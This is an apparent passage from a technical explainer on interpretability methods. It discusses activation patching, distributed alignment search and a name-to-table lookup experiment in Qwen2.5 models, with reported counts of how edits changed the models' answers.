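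Researchers can also know exactly the effect of changing the whole input. Copying all of one layer's activations from a source run into a base run must have the same effect, because the later layers receive no other input that differs between the runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used this effect as a reference for distributed alignment search (DAS). On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying only the direction that DAS had learned had three times the effect of copying the whole state just before the output.

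For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of the part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

If changing the whole state has an effect of T and changing one part has an effect of 3T, the rest must have an effect of about −2T. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is usually trained with an objective that rewards ever larger changes in the answer, so it selects directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally oppose. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match T instead, its effects came close to T across fourteen models. A learned edit is therefore not better evidence for a shared variable when it changes several downstream uses more than the whole state does.

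He and Wu tried the three-answer test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answered a question about ownership with a person's name. The user then showed it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person it had just named. The researchers replaced the layer 4 activations at that name with those from a donor run with a different owner and a different table. The model then gave the code listed for the donor's name in the current table in 71 of 128 cases, compared with 12 without the edit. It gave the donor's own code in 11 cases, compared with 5 without the edit.

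They then swapped the attention patterns that the model uses to read the table in its last eight layers between the edited and unedited runs. In 70 of the 72 cases where the edit had changed the answer, restoring the original patterns cancelled the edit's effect and installing the new ones reproduced it. Random changes of the same size did both in only 2 cases. This is good evidence that the model used the name to find an entry in the table.

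In 56 cases, though, the edit changed nothing. Other routes probably contributed, because correct answers fell only from 100 to 69 when the researchers replaced the name's signals to later positions with averages. The edit was also close to the input, where replacing the activations at a name resembles replacing the name itself. The task used the name only once, so it tested whether the model combined information, not whether several uses share a variable.

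The test also requires each hypothesis to predict an exact answer. Shih and colleagues point out that ordinary word tasks, such as translation, have no explicit state with a known rule for updating it. But researchers can supply such a rule in the prompt, as in the earlier game where France is worth 7 points and China 4. With a donor prompt that makes China worth 9, the model would answer 7 if it ignored the edit, 9 if the edit carried over the donor's answer, and 4 if the edit changed the country and the model applied the current prompt's rule. Adding several such rules to the same prompt would extend He and Wu's three-receiver test to a pretrained model.
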